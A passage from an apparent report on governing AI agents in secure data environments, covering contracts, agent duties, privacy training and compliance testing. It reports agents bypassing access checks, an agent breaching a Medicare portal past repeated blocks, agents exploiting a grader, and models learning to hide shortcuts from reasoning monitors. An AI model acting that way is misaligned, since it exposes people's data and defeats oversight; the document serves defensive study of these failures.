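Builders shouldn't rely on the agent's conduct to prevent leaks, even where it helps. Smith and colleagues warn that conflicting or malicious text can override an instruction to stay in one folder. A sandbox, a restricted space in which the agent's code runs, can block access to other folders and the internet.

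In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar weakness in a business database holding many customers' data. Each agent's login covered several customers, but its task concerned only one. In one version, the agent named the customer whose data it wanted, and the server checked that the login allowed it. When given a plausible reason, agents asked for another customer's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. Another version removed the customer's name from the request so that agents could not choose whose data to ask for, but in 12 of 56 trials they got round this by changing the setting that defined which customers they could access.

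In a secure environment, the server should take the project number from the researcher's verified login, and the agent should have no way to enter or change it. An agent on a project approved only for health records then couldn't open an earnings file, whatever it had read or concluded during the session.

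## Rules of conduct for the agent

File permissions can keep an agent out of data that its project doesn't cover, but the agent still decides what to do with the data it is allowed to open. Human researchers face the same choices, which data holders address through contracts and training. The agent's duties can start from what those contracts and training require.

### What researchers agree to

The *Trusted Research Environment Data Access Agreement Template* (2023) is a British model contract between the organisation that runs a secure environment and the one responsible for the researchers. A working group of data custodians and policymakers wrote it. The June 2026 release, the UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE/SDE Data Access Agreement (DAA)* (2026), has separate versions for personal and non-personal data. Organisations should leave its clauses unchanged but may adapt the annexes,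 so a data holder could add rules for agents to the annexes.

Researchers accept a short list of terms instead of signing the contract. The 2023 template suggests showing these terms on screen when they log in. Researchers must keep the data confidential, use them only for the approved project and report any breach immediately. They must not try to identify or contact anyone, link the data to datasets outside the project, share their login or take out results without output checking.

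OneLondon's *London SDE Data Access Request Form Template* (2026), from an NHS secure environment, includes a longer version of this contract. It also bans sharing screenshots and copying datasets unnecessarily, and it warns users that staff may log their activity, including any code they submit. Linked data can bring further conditions. For example, UK LLC's *Complete your project governance* (2026) requires researchers to accept the data owners' terms as well as UK LLC's own.

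An AI agent can't accept any of these terms. In the London contract, which defines approved users as "employees, agents and independent contractors", "agents" almost certainly means people who act for the organisation, since each user must complete training and accept the terms. An AI agent would count as a tool. NHS England (2024) lets users work only with third-party tools that it has made available, so a researcher there could not bring in an agent on their own authority.

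Under the 2023 terms, researchers must also complete the Office for National Statistics' Safe Researcher Training or an equivalent course. The template allows someone with provisional accreditation to work under the supervision of a fully accredited researcher, and this is probably the existing status closest to an agent's.

Codes outside the UK also place responsibility on the researcher. *Generative AI Tools in Research*, from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, makes researchers responsible for their use of these tools and requires them to acknowledge it where appropriate. They may not enter confidential data, because the laboratory has no negotiated agreements with the providers. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission updates guidance on generative AI use in research*, the Commission's updated guidelines also hold researchers ultimately responsible. Neither code was written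 for microdata, but the US Census Bureau's handbook for researchers was. It bans researchers from using records to make decisions about a particular person or business, a rule that would apply equally well to an agent.

### Nine duties

A duty such as "respect confidentiality" is hard to check, so each duty below describes an act that someone can look for in the record of a session.

| Duty | What the agent does |
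|---|---|
| Stay within the approved purpose | Opens only the files and columns the question needs, and asks before using others |
| Read aggregates before rows | Starts with column names and counts, and records a reason before printing any row |
| Never try to identify anyone | Runs no query meant to single out a person, and links no unapproved file |
| Treat text in records as data | Ignores instructions in notes, column labels and documents |
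| Keep a release log | Lists every statistic the project has released or asked to release, with its exact group and count |
| Propose the least detailed output that answers the question | Merges categories or drops figures the question doesn't need |
| Never approve its own release | Drafts the request and leaves the decision to a person |
| Stop at a refusal | Ends the attempt, tells the user and looks for no other route |
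| Report a mistake at once | Tells the user and the environment's staff before trying to repair it |

The duties on purpose, identification, release, refusals and mistakes come almost directly from the contracts. The other four adapt the contracts' terms to the way agents work. No contract requires a person to read aggregates first, because a researcher can glance at a few rows without copying them, whereas an agent creates a copy when it prints them. The agent may still need to see some values, for example if dates appear in two formats, but it can print only the column concerned.

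An agent should not obey instructions it finds in the free text of records, such as a patient's notes, whether or not anyone meant them as an attack. People don't usually obey such text either. The Commission's guidelines warn research funders about a similar risk from "hidden prompts", instructions that someone has concealed in a document to influence an AI tool.

The ban on identification needs some interpretation, because an agent has to look for small groups in order to protect them. Counting patients in age groups chosen for the project beforehand is ordinary disclosure control. Narrowing a group by operation date and then by occupation until only one patient remains is an attempt to single someone out, unless the research question requires that combination.

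Both contracts require organisations to report anything in the data that might permit identification. This would cover most detailed records if read literally, because so many people have a unique combination of a few characteristics. The requirement makes more sense for identifiers that should not be in the data, such as a name in a clinical note. The agent should report which column and record contain the name without repeating it.

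### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents the Australian government later released to parliament.

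The agent then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks, retrieved public and non-public files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI discovered the breach during a later review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

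Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government had no evidence that personal information had been accessed, though its investigation was continuing (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

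The portal was a public website, not a secure environment, and no account mentions a data access agreement between OpenAI and either agency. The nine duties therefore apply only by analogy, but the agent clearly broke several of them. It entered non-public parts of a government system, which its task did not authorise, and it did not stop when it was refused. After the first attempt failed, it could reasonably have looked for published figures at a second agency, but not for another way to get non-public data. It then took files that nobody had approved for release. No account says that the agent reported any of this, and OpenAI learned of it only from the later review.

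OpenAI was also slow to report the breach. The 2023 template requires an organisation to inform the data holder within 12 hours of becoming aware of unauthorised access, and the London contract requires it within 48 hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the breach to report it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company has learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

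Contracts for health data already contain a usable standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's users did not intend. The deadline for reporting a problem runs from when an organisation becomes aware of it, however little it understands about the cause. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard, which may be true of AI developers.

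The main lesson for an agent in a secure environment is that when it is refused information, it should not try to get that information another way. For example, it should not use an ordinary function to recalculate a small cell that checking software has hidden, or search elsewhere for a copy of a closed folder.

Policy refusals can be hard to tell from technical faults, and an agent that gave up at every error message would be useless. If it misspells a column name, it should correct the name and try again. "Permission denied" might mean that a policy forbids access or that someone set up a folder incorrectly, and when the agent can't tell which, it should ask. The environment can help by giving every policy refusal the same recognisable code.

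### A session on the invented file

Suppose a researcher asks for the mean income, by age group, of patients with the condition in the invented district. The agent uses a local model, and the environment requires every released figure to be based on at least 10 patients.

The agent first reads the project's application and release log. The application covers age and income for these patients and names two age groups, under 80 and 80 or over. The log is empty. The file also has a column of clinical notes, which the agent does not read because it doesn't need them to answer the question.

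Next, it asks for the column names and the number of patients, not rows, in each age group. The answer is 11 patients under 80 and one aged 80 or over. Its written reasoning might then be:

> The older group has only one patient, which is below the minimum of 10, and its mean would be that patient's income, so I won't calculate it. Releasing both the under-80 mean and the all-ages mean would let a reader work out the same figure by subtraction. I'll calculate only the under-80 mean, because it doesn't use this patient's record and matches a group in the application. I don't need to see the patient's row to do this.

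The agent calculates a mean of 30,000 for the 11 younger patients. It also calculates the largest patient's share of their total income, which the output checker will need. It then writes to the researcher:

> The mean income of patients under 80 is 30,000. I haven't calculated a mean for patients aged 80 or over, because the group is too small to release. I've also left out the all-ages mean, since the two means together could reveal an individual's income. A larger area might allow a comparison by age, if your approval covers it. I've drafted a release request for the under-80 mean for you to check before you submit it.

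The note leaves out the exact size of the older group because researchers often paste such notes into drafts. The researcher is entitled to know the size and can find it in the session's record. The release request can include more detail because it stays inside the environment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Mean income of 30,000 |
| Group | Patients with the condition in the district, under 80 |
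| Number of patients | 11 |
| Largest patient's share of total income | 18% |
| Earlier releases from the project | None |
| Conflicts with | Any mean or total income for all ages in this district |
| Prepared by | The agent, for the named researcher |
| Decision | Left to the output checker |

The agent adds the same details to the release log and marks the result as requested. It has no access to the export folder, so the result can leave only if the researcher submits the request and the checker approves it.

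Suppose the researcher then asks for an all-ages mean to use in the paper's abstract. The agent can calculate it inside the environment, because the researcher is allowed to see the records. But if the under-80 mean has already left the environment, the all-ages mean must not leave too. If neither has left, the researcher can choose which one to release, and the agent should point out that 50,000 is far above what most of these patients earn. If the agent ran on a hosted model, it could not calculate both means, because the provider would receive them.

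If the agent had run a routine command to print the mean for every age group before checking the counts, the output would have shown the man's income. In that case, the agent should stop, report that its code printed a mean for a group of one, and say where the output is stored, without repeating the figure. With a local model, this would probably be a minor incident, since the figure never left the environment. With a hosted model, it would be unauthorised disclosure, and the researcher's organisation would have 12 or 48 hours to report it.

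### When the user and the environment disagree

If a researcher tells the agent to print the older patient's row because "the project is approved", the agent should still follow the environment's policy. A researcher can give the agent less access than the project allows, but can't give it more than the researcher has. Under the London contract, any change to the agreement needs the written signatures of both organisations, so a researcher can't extend the project through a prompt.

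A researcher's claim of approval will sometimes be true, for instance because staff approved an extra column that morning. Staff should record that approval in the project's settings, where the agent can check it. This may delay an honest researcher, but the alternative is an agent that accepts any claim of approval, and several of the models tested on synthetic patient data opened identifiers they didn't need after such a claim.

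It is harder to decide what the agent should do after it declines a request. Reporting every refusal to staff would produce many false accusations, since most of the refused requests would be misunderstandings. Researchers might also stop explaining to the agent what they were trying to do. The agent would do better to tell the researcher why it won't proceed and leave the request in the session's record, which users already accept that staff may read. If the researcher asks the agent to keep something out of the record, it should refuse that too.

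If a data holder bans pre-trained models, as UK LLC does, the agent should not be used there, however well it would behave.

### When caution ruins the research

An agent that withheld every result would comply with nearly all of the nine duties, but it would waste data that the contracts make available for the public good. Strict instructions can make agents too cautious, as the skipped lookups in the tests with synthetic patients showed.

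Suppose the study covers 40 districts, each with at least 10 patients under 80, but 25 of them have fewer than 10 patients aged 80 or over. If the agent drops those 25 districts entirely, the remaining 15 would probably be the more populous ones, and readers would learn little about rural areas. If it drops only the older group's mean and the all-ages mean in those 25 districts, it keeps an under-80 mean for all 40. The agent could then restore the comparison by age with a single mean for the older patients of all 40 districts, once someone has checked that mean against the district figures.

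The agent should name the specific rule behind every result it leaves out, rather than just citing "privacy reasons", so that the researcher can challenge the decision or ask the checker for an exception. It should also offer the most useful alternative that the rules allow.

### What a refusal can reveal

An agent can disclose a fact about someone by refusing a query. Suppose users can query the records only through an agent, which refuses to release statistics on groups of fewer than ten. A user knows that nine of ten particular people have a certain condition, and can describe all ten closely enough to select their records. The user asks for the mean income of those among the ten who have the condition. The user learns that the tenth person has the condition if the agent answers, or doesn't have it if the agent refuses.

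The user learns the diagnosis from the refusal itself, so vaguer wording would not help. The agent could avoid this by deciding whether to refuse based on the question, before it looks at the count. It would answer only for groups that the data holder had approved in advance and refuse any hand-picked list of people. Adding noise to the count before comparing it with the threshold also works, but uses some of the privacy budget.

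In the worked session, the researcher learns nothing from the refusal that they couldn't see in the microdata. The risk arises when the paper is published, because readers who see a row marked "80 or over: too few patients" would learn that the district has fewer than 10 such patients. If the paper instead reports only under-80 means for every district, the absence of an 80-or-over row no longer depends on how many older patients this district has.

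### Who is accountable

Under the contracts, if a researcher breaks the terms, their organisation is in breach and the data holder can suspend access at once. NHS England also binds each user personally at every login and requires them to reimburse losses from a breach. Since an agent is a tool under these contracts, its mistakes would normally count as those of the researcher who ran it.

That is reasonable for release requests, because a researcher can read a one-page request before submitting it. It is less fair for the hundreds of queries an agent may run between requests, especially if the data holder chose and installed the agent. The London contract nevertheless excludes the data holder's liability for losses from using the data. An organisation whose researchers use an agent supplied by the data holder should probably negotiate this point.

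It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The researcher would answer for the instructions and the release request, the data holder for the agent's permissions and the tools it installed, and the developer for a model that ignores clear instructions. Each session would still need one named person whom staff can contact, because otherwise a problem could pass between all three without anyone acting on it.

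The Medicare case shows how unclear the law can be without such a contract. When OpenAI apologised on 29 September, the Australian government wanted to pursue criminal charges if possible but had not yet worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government was also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome.

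### Whether conduct matters under strict technical limits

If an agent can reach the records only through a differentially private interface with a fixed privacy budget, its conduct has little effect on confidentiality, so the data holder has good reason to worry less about the agent's character. The agent could still waste the budget or misreport the results.

Most secure environments let researchers run code on the microdata. Software there can fully enforce some of the agent's duties. For instance, it can deny the agent access to the export folder and keep the release log itself. But it can't reliably determine whether a query is meant to identify someone or whether a less detailed table would answer the question. It also can't report a mistake it doesn't detect, such as a miscoded missing answer.

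An agent's conduct also affects how often it tests access controls. Suppose a control wrongly allows one attempt in 1,000. An agent that stops at the first refusal has a 0.1% chance of getting in, compared with 63% for an agent that keeps trying after refusals and makes 1,000 independent attempts.

Data holders still shouldn't rely on an agent's conduct where they can set a technical limit, since agents can lose their instructions during a long session. The Medicare portal had access blocks, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". It might not have happened if the blocks had been better or if the agent had accepted the first one.

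## Training an agent to follow disclosure rules

An agent that follows disclosure rules only because they are in its instructions may stop following them when those instructions drop out of a long session. Training could make it follow the rules for longer, since models in Chen's experiments mostly kept the norms they had learned in training. The numerical limits differ between environments, so training can't supply them, but it could teach an agent to look up the local limits and apply them without a reminder.

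### Contextual integrity

Much of the research on training agents to protect privacy starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 account of privacy. Under this account, whether it is right to share information depends on the norms of the setting, so disclosing a fact can be wrong even if the fact isn't secret. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that this helps to judge whether an agent should share something it is technically allowed to share.

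A flow of information has five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be passed on. In the invented file, the income of the man over 80 may go from the data holder to an approved researcher for an approved project. If the researcher then gives the figure to a journal's readers, or a hosted agent sends it to the model's provider, the same information has gone to a recipient the norms don't allow.

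Compliance with everyday privacy norms is hard to score. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge whether agents' messages leaked sensitive information, and pairs of people agreed 78.4% of the time. Compliance is easier to score in secure environments, because many of their norms are written rules or numerical limits that software can check. But contextual integrity is a poor guide to differencing if an agent judges each flow separately. In the invented file, for example, either mean could be a proper release on its own, but the two together reveal the man's income.

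### Privacy instructions and PrivacyChecker

The easiest intervention is to add a privacy instruction to the agent's prompt. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 cases in which an agent has gathered information with its tools and must act on it, for example by sending a message. With the instruction, one model classified private details as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked about them, but leaked them in 33.1% of cases. Its written reasoning was mostly about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

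PrivacyChecker works without training. Before the model acts, PrivacyChecker prompts it to list every flow of information by its five features, decide whether each one is appropriate and give a reason. The model then writes its message, leaving out or generalising whatever it judged inappropriate.

| Model | Leaks with privacy instruction | Leaks with PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
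| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 → 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 → 2.45 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 → 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 → 2.65 |

The paper describes this as a reduction of over 75% with no loss of performance, which overstates the results. Of the eight models tested, only DeepSeek-R1 had a reduction of over 75%, and helpfulness fell at least slightly in all eight.

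The team also read the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information. In 18 it had wrongly judged the flow acceptable, and in 11 it had judged correctly but included the information anyway. Writing the judgements down seems to help, since Qwen3-14B's leakage rose from 15.9% to 30.6% when it had to make them without stating them.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Trainers can also fine-tune the model, for instance by showing it pairs of replies and making the better one more likely. *PrivAct* (2026) applied this preference training to four base models and balanced privacy and helpfulness better than privacy prompts did. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

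A thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), trained models with a reward that credits appropriate disclosure and penalises inappropriate disclosure. Asking models to reason about contextual integrity had already reduced leakage on PrivacyLens, but it made them somewhat less helpful. Reinforcement learning reduced leakage further while keeping or improving helpfulness. Tamber and colleagues object that the reward only checks whether listed strings appear in the reply. They had a language model score replies instead, using people's notes on what two earlier replies to the same request had leaked or omitted. They report strong gains for small open models.

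A reward that ignores privacy can make leakage worse. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) trained research agents whose searches could reveal private information. When the reward covered only task performance, leakage rose considerably within 20 steps of training and fell only slightly near the end. A version with a privacy penalty, PA-DR, improved both performance and privacy. An agent trained only to produce good statistical analyses might well also leak more as it trains.

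In the newest study, *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) test whether an observer can infer a private fact that the agent never states. They trained a shopping agent whose users included personal details in their requests. When the store's assistant asked about the customer's circumstances, the agent often answered vaguely. After one user described a spouse's gender transition, the agent said that the customer "is going through a personal transition".

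The TWAIN method runs each task in two versions that differ only in private details the task doesn't need. For example, the user's pension fund has collapsed in one version, while the user has a small side business in the other. A second model is given everything the store receives and predicts which version is real. The agent's reward is its success at the task minus a penalty that increases with how strongly this information points to the right version.

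These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 128 test tasks that the agent could hardly complete without talking to the store's assistant. The last column is 0 if the observer does no better than guessing and 100 if the observer is always right.

| Method | Task success | Runs that stated a sensitive detail | Observer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 58.6% | 50.0% | 80.9 |
| Privacy instruction | 62.3% | 44.1% | 78.9 |
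| PrivacyChecker | 38.1% | 8.6% | 26.6 |
| Training on task success only | 87.7% | 50.8% | 91.0 |
| PA-DR, which penalises leaks in searches | 91.2% | 45.3% | 86.3 |
| Penalty for stating sensitive details | 90.2% | 14.8% | 50.8 |
| TWAIN | 83.8% | 2.0% | 3.1 |

The observer picked the right version about 90% of the time without protection and about 52% of the time with TWAIN. PA-DR failed here because the agent leaked information through its messages, and the penalty covered only searches. PrivacyChecker gave some protection but reduced the number of successful tasks by a third, a much larger drop than on PrivacyLens.

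TWAIN did less well in a separate messaging test, where the observer's advantage fell from 59.1 to 19.4 and helpfulness from 2.75 to 2.60. Each trained result comes from a single run of 60 steps. The store's assistant asked a scripted question, so an observer who could ask follow-up questions might learn more.

TWAIN's comparison resembles the one in differential privacy, but it would not work directly on exact statistics. If the man over 80 earned 60,000 instead of 270,000, the mean for all 12 patients would fall from 50,000 to 32,500. A penalty for any visible difference would therefore forbid every exact figure that includes him. The method would work for the agent's notes, file names and choice of groups, none of which should depend on his income.

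### A training design for disclosure control

None of these studies trained an agent on statistical disclosure control. Their agents shop, search and write messages, and their tasks involve no minimum counts or comparisons with earlier tables. The approach could be adapted to microdata using invented files and tasks, a program that calculates disclosure, and a reward.

A generator would first produce files of invented people, some of them unusual enough to be at risk of being identified. The files should have the faults of real ones, such as several rows per patient and codes for missing answers. Because the trainers know every invented person's true values, they can test whether a session revealed any of those values.

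Each task needs a correct analysis that software can compute. Some questions should have a fully safe answer, some should require the agent to merge categories, and a few should have no releasable answer. If caution were always right, the agent would learn to be cautious without looking at the data. The local rules should vary between tasks, and some tasks should begin with a release log from earlier sessions.

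The disclosure calculator would collect everything that crossed a boundary during the session, including messages and files. SACRO's software could check single tables. To detect differencing in totals, the calculator can write each released total as a row of a matrix A, with a 1 for every person in the group and a 0 for everyone else. If x is the list of incomes and b the list of released totals, then

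A x = b

A reader can calculate one person's income exactly if some combination of the rows leaves a 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. In the invented file, subtracting the under-80 row from the all-ages row does this. To detect approximate leaks, the calculator can find the lowest and highest income each person could have, given the released totals and that no income in the file is negative. It counts a leak if that range is too narrow. The test cautiously assumes that the reader knows who belongs to each group.

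The reward is then

R = U − λL

where U is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, L is the number of people exposed over the whole session, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains agents to protect the interests of the people they act for, balances usefulness against a leakage score in a similar way, with a default weight of 0.5.

L has to cover the whole session because each of the two means is harmless on its own. Penalising each output separately would teach the agent that releasing both is safe. L should also count the people exposed rather than the share of outputs that leak, because the agent could lower that share by releasing 49 harmless tables alongside one leak. MosaicLeaks penalises each batch of searches for what it adds to the leakage so far. The same method would penalise the release of the second mean, which exposed the man.

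Some duties need their own terms in the reward. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) gives task success a weight of 0.60 and subtracts 0.20 times a measure of unnecessary access, among other terms. This penalty would help teach an agent to open only the columns it needs. An agent should lose less reward for a mistake it reports than for one it hides, but it should still lose some, or it could gain by making mistakes to report.

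### Choosing the penalty

Suppose the researcher asks for mean income by age in the invented district. Reporting both the all-ages and under-80 means scores 1 for quality but exposes one man's income. Reporting only the under-80 mean scores 0.8, and refusing scores 0. Suppose also that the calculator detects the leak 90% of the time, and 5% of careful sessions are penalised because of an agent's mistake or a false alarm.

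| Average reward | Formula | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report both means | 1 − 0.9λ | **0.91** | 0.10 | −17.00 |
| Report the under-80 mean | 0.8 − 0.05λ | 0.795 | **0.75** | −0.20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The agent gets more reward by leaking under the weak penalty, while under the heavy one even a small risk of a mistake makes refusal the best choice. Reporting only the under-80 mean earns the most reward when λ is between about 0.24 and 16, so a suitable λ looks easy to choose.

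A suitable penalty weight λ is much harder to find when the task is difficult. Suppose another question involves many small districts, so a careful answer scores only 0.3 and still incurs a penalty 40% of the time. Its average reward is 0.3 − 0.4λ, while the leaky answer still gets 1 − 0.9λ and refusing gets 0. Leaking has the highest average reward until λ reaches 1.11, and refusing does after that, so no value of λ makes the careful answer best.

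The better solution is to change how the reward measures quality. Suppose the best answer that the rules allow scores 1 for quality, and disclosive detail adds nothing. The careful answer to the difficult question then gets a reward of 1 − 0.4λ, which beats both alternatives for any λ between 0 and 2.5. For the easy question the range is 0 to 20, so λ = 1 would work for both.

TWAIN's results fit this. Its private details were irrelevant to the task, so revealing them did not raise the agent's task score. When He and colleagues halved the penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.25, the agent still learned to withhold them, but took 33 training steps instead of 17. Capping the penalty at a low level was more harmful, because most leaks then received the same penalty and the agent had little reason to prefer a small leak to a large one.

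### Learning the calculator's blind spots

If the calculator that sets the penalty checks only tables, an agent that writes "one patient in his eighties earns far more than the rest" in a message gets full marks for the answer and no penalty. Attempts that avoid detection score better, so training makes them more common even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In TWAIN's comparison, PA-DR's penalty applied in only 2.8% of training runs, and the leak through messages continued throughout.

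Some agents also exploit a scoring program knowingly. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded their work, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. The agents had instructions not to cheat, but 14% did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

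Models' tendency to cheat may be weakening. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. More honest models would help with deliberate exploits, but not with blind spots that training rewards by accident. To catch those, trainers need other checks that never contribute to the reward. He and colleagues measured leakage with two observer models that had played no part in training, and a third that they trained on the agent's behaviour. For microdata, a statistician should also read a sample of high-scoring sessions.

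### Learning to hide the steps

Google has shown why it is risky for trainers to penalise an agent for what it writes in its reasoning, for example when it considers looking up a particular person.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training that takes a model's written reasoning into account. It used a small run that was not part of any production model and looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left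 unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

Staff in a secure environment rely on the session's record to find out why an agent ran a query. An agent that had learned to omit its reasons would be harder to supervise than one that openly planned something forbidden. The reward should therefore depend on what the agent does and releases, not on its reasoning. PrivacyChecker's results also support this, since models leaked less when they wrote their judgements down.

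If the model is hosted outside the secure environment, its reasoning is also outside and may contain confidential figures. Penalising those figures would again put training pressure on the reasoning. It would be better to limit what the tools return, so that the model never receives a figure it shouldn't repeat. If the model runs locally, its reasoning can stay in a protected log.

### Why the training data should be invented

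Trainers could use real confidential records instead, so that the agent practises on the data it will eventually analyse. But a model can memorise its training rows, so the trained agent would need checking before it could leave the environment or work on another project. Reinforcement learning adds to the exposure because it repeats each task. In the least-privilege study, the agent attempted each task eight times; with real records, a patient's row could appear in all eight attempts.

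Real records would also complicate the scoring, because the calculator has to compare the agent's outputs with individuals' true values, and people have to read the sessions where something went wrong. If the records describe invented people, trainers can do this on ordinary computers and publish the whole set-up for others to inspect.

The evidence that such lessons carry over is encouraging but limited. He et al. trained on 200 generated shopping tasks and tested on 128 from another benchmark, with users the agent had not encountered. The observer's advantage stayed between 1.6 and 7.6 across different prompt formats and websites. In the thesis on contextual integrity, training on synthetic examples also improved results on PrivacyLens, where the cases are longer and involve more tool use. However, both studies used artificial test cases.

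Real microdata would be a harder test, because an agent can fail on categories specific to one dataset, as happened with housing tenure in the Next Steps survey. An agent trained on invented files might learn to protect small age groups but miss that an unfamiliar occupation code describes one person. Generated data can also over-represent some subjects. Tamber and colleagues had to limit the share of each subject because all three of their generator models produced too many health scenarios.

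Trainers can reduce the risk that an agent repeats familiar rules instead of reading the local ones by varying the files and rules widely, and can test for it by keeping some kinds out of training. For example, if an agent has practised with minimum counts of 5 and 10, trainers can test whether it follows a minimum of 7 in a new environment. Public-use files, which data holders have already treated for release, could add realistic survey structure to the training data. The trained agent can then work on confidential records inside the secure environment with its weights fixed.

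## Testing and auditing whether an agent complies

Before an agent works on confidential records, the data holder needs evidence that it follows the rules in that environment. A high score in training is weak evidence, because training also rewards violations that the scoring program fails to detect. The data holder therefore needs to test the agent separately before admitting it and check its real sessions afterwards.

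### A test suite with known answers

Testers can use invented files like those used in training, as long as the agent has never practised on the test files. With invented files, testers know the right answer to each question and which people in the files a careless release would expose.

Most test tasks should be ordinary research questions. Others should recreate conditions in which agents have failed, such as a session long enough for the software to summarise it, a clinical note that contains an instruction, or a user who claims that staff have approved everything. Each task needs separate scores for the answer and for disclosure, because an agent that refused everything would pass a test of disclosure alone.

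Testers should judge whether an agent complied from the environment's own records. In their tests of access to customer data, Baig and colleagues judged each trial from the server's audit log and ignored the agent's account of what it had done. They also found that one of their earlier checks recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned, so it could never fail. To guard against this, testers can run a deliberately careless agent that always releases both means for the 12 patients, and confirm that the test suite catches it.

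Because the data are invented, testers can also switch off the environment's technical controls. With the controls on, a test may find no breach only because software blocked everything the agent tried. Baig and colleagues at first pooled trials in which the server would have refused any improper request with trials that depended on the agent's restraint. This made some models look more resistant than they were.

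### Marker records

A marker record describes an invented person with values that occur nowhere else, such as an income of 271,843. Software can search for that number in release requests, messages to a model provider, saved notes and temporary files. A match almost certainly means the record has escaped, and the location of the match shows how it got out.

Finding no match proves much less, because the agent might have written "about 272,000" or converted the figure to a monthly income. The search would also miss differencing, where the number itself never appears.

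Markers in real files can distort research. Adding this one to the 12 patients would raise their mean income from 50,000 to about 67,000. Putting it in a file that no approved project needs would avoid this, and finding it in a session's log would show that the agent had opened something it shouldn't have.

### Replaying a session

A replay passes the full log of a session through a disclosure calculator like the one used in training. The log must include the code the agent ran, the version of the data, and every message and file that crossed a boundary. The calculator reruns the code to identify which people each statistic covered. It then combines this with the project's earlier releases to work out the range of incomes each person could have.

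For the invented file, the ranges below assume that no income is negative and that the reader knows who is in each group.

| Released so far | Man aged 80 or over | Each patient under 80 |
|---|---|---|
| All-ages mean | 0 to 600,000 | 0 to 600,000 |
| All-ages and under-80 means | Exactly 270,000 | 0 to 330,000 |

The under-80 mean triggers the alarm even though it does not include the man. If a provider hosts the model, a separate replay should cover everything the provider received.

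A clean replay is evidence about only one session, and it covers only what the log recorded and the calculator can process, so a person still has to read any text. A replay can prevent a disclosure if it is run before release, but after release it can only detect one, as happened with the Medicare breach. For this reason, Lahjouji and Colaco call auditing "necessary but not sufficient".

### How much a clean set of tests proves

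Suppose an agent completes n independent test sessions without a leak. If its true leak rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

| Sessions without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in 10,000 sessions |
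|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that leaked in one session out of 1,000 would pass a 300-session test 74% of the time. Baig and colleagues point out that passing a number of trials can put an upper limit on how often an agent is likely to leak, but can't rule out a leak.

If one of the 300 sessions leaks, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Testers who then fix the fault need 300 new sessions, because repeating the old ones would mainly show that the fix works on a case they already know.

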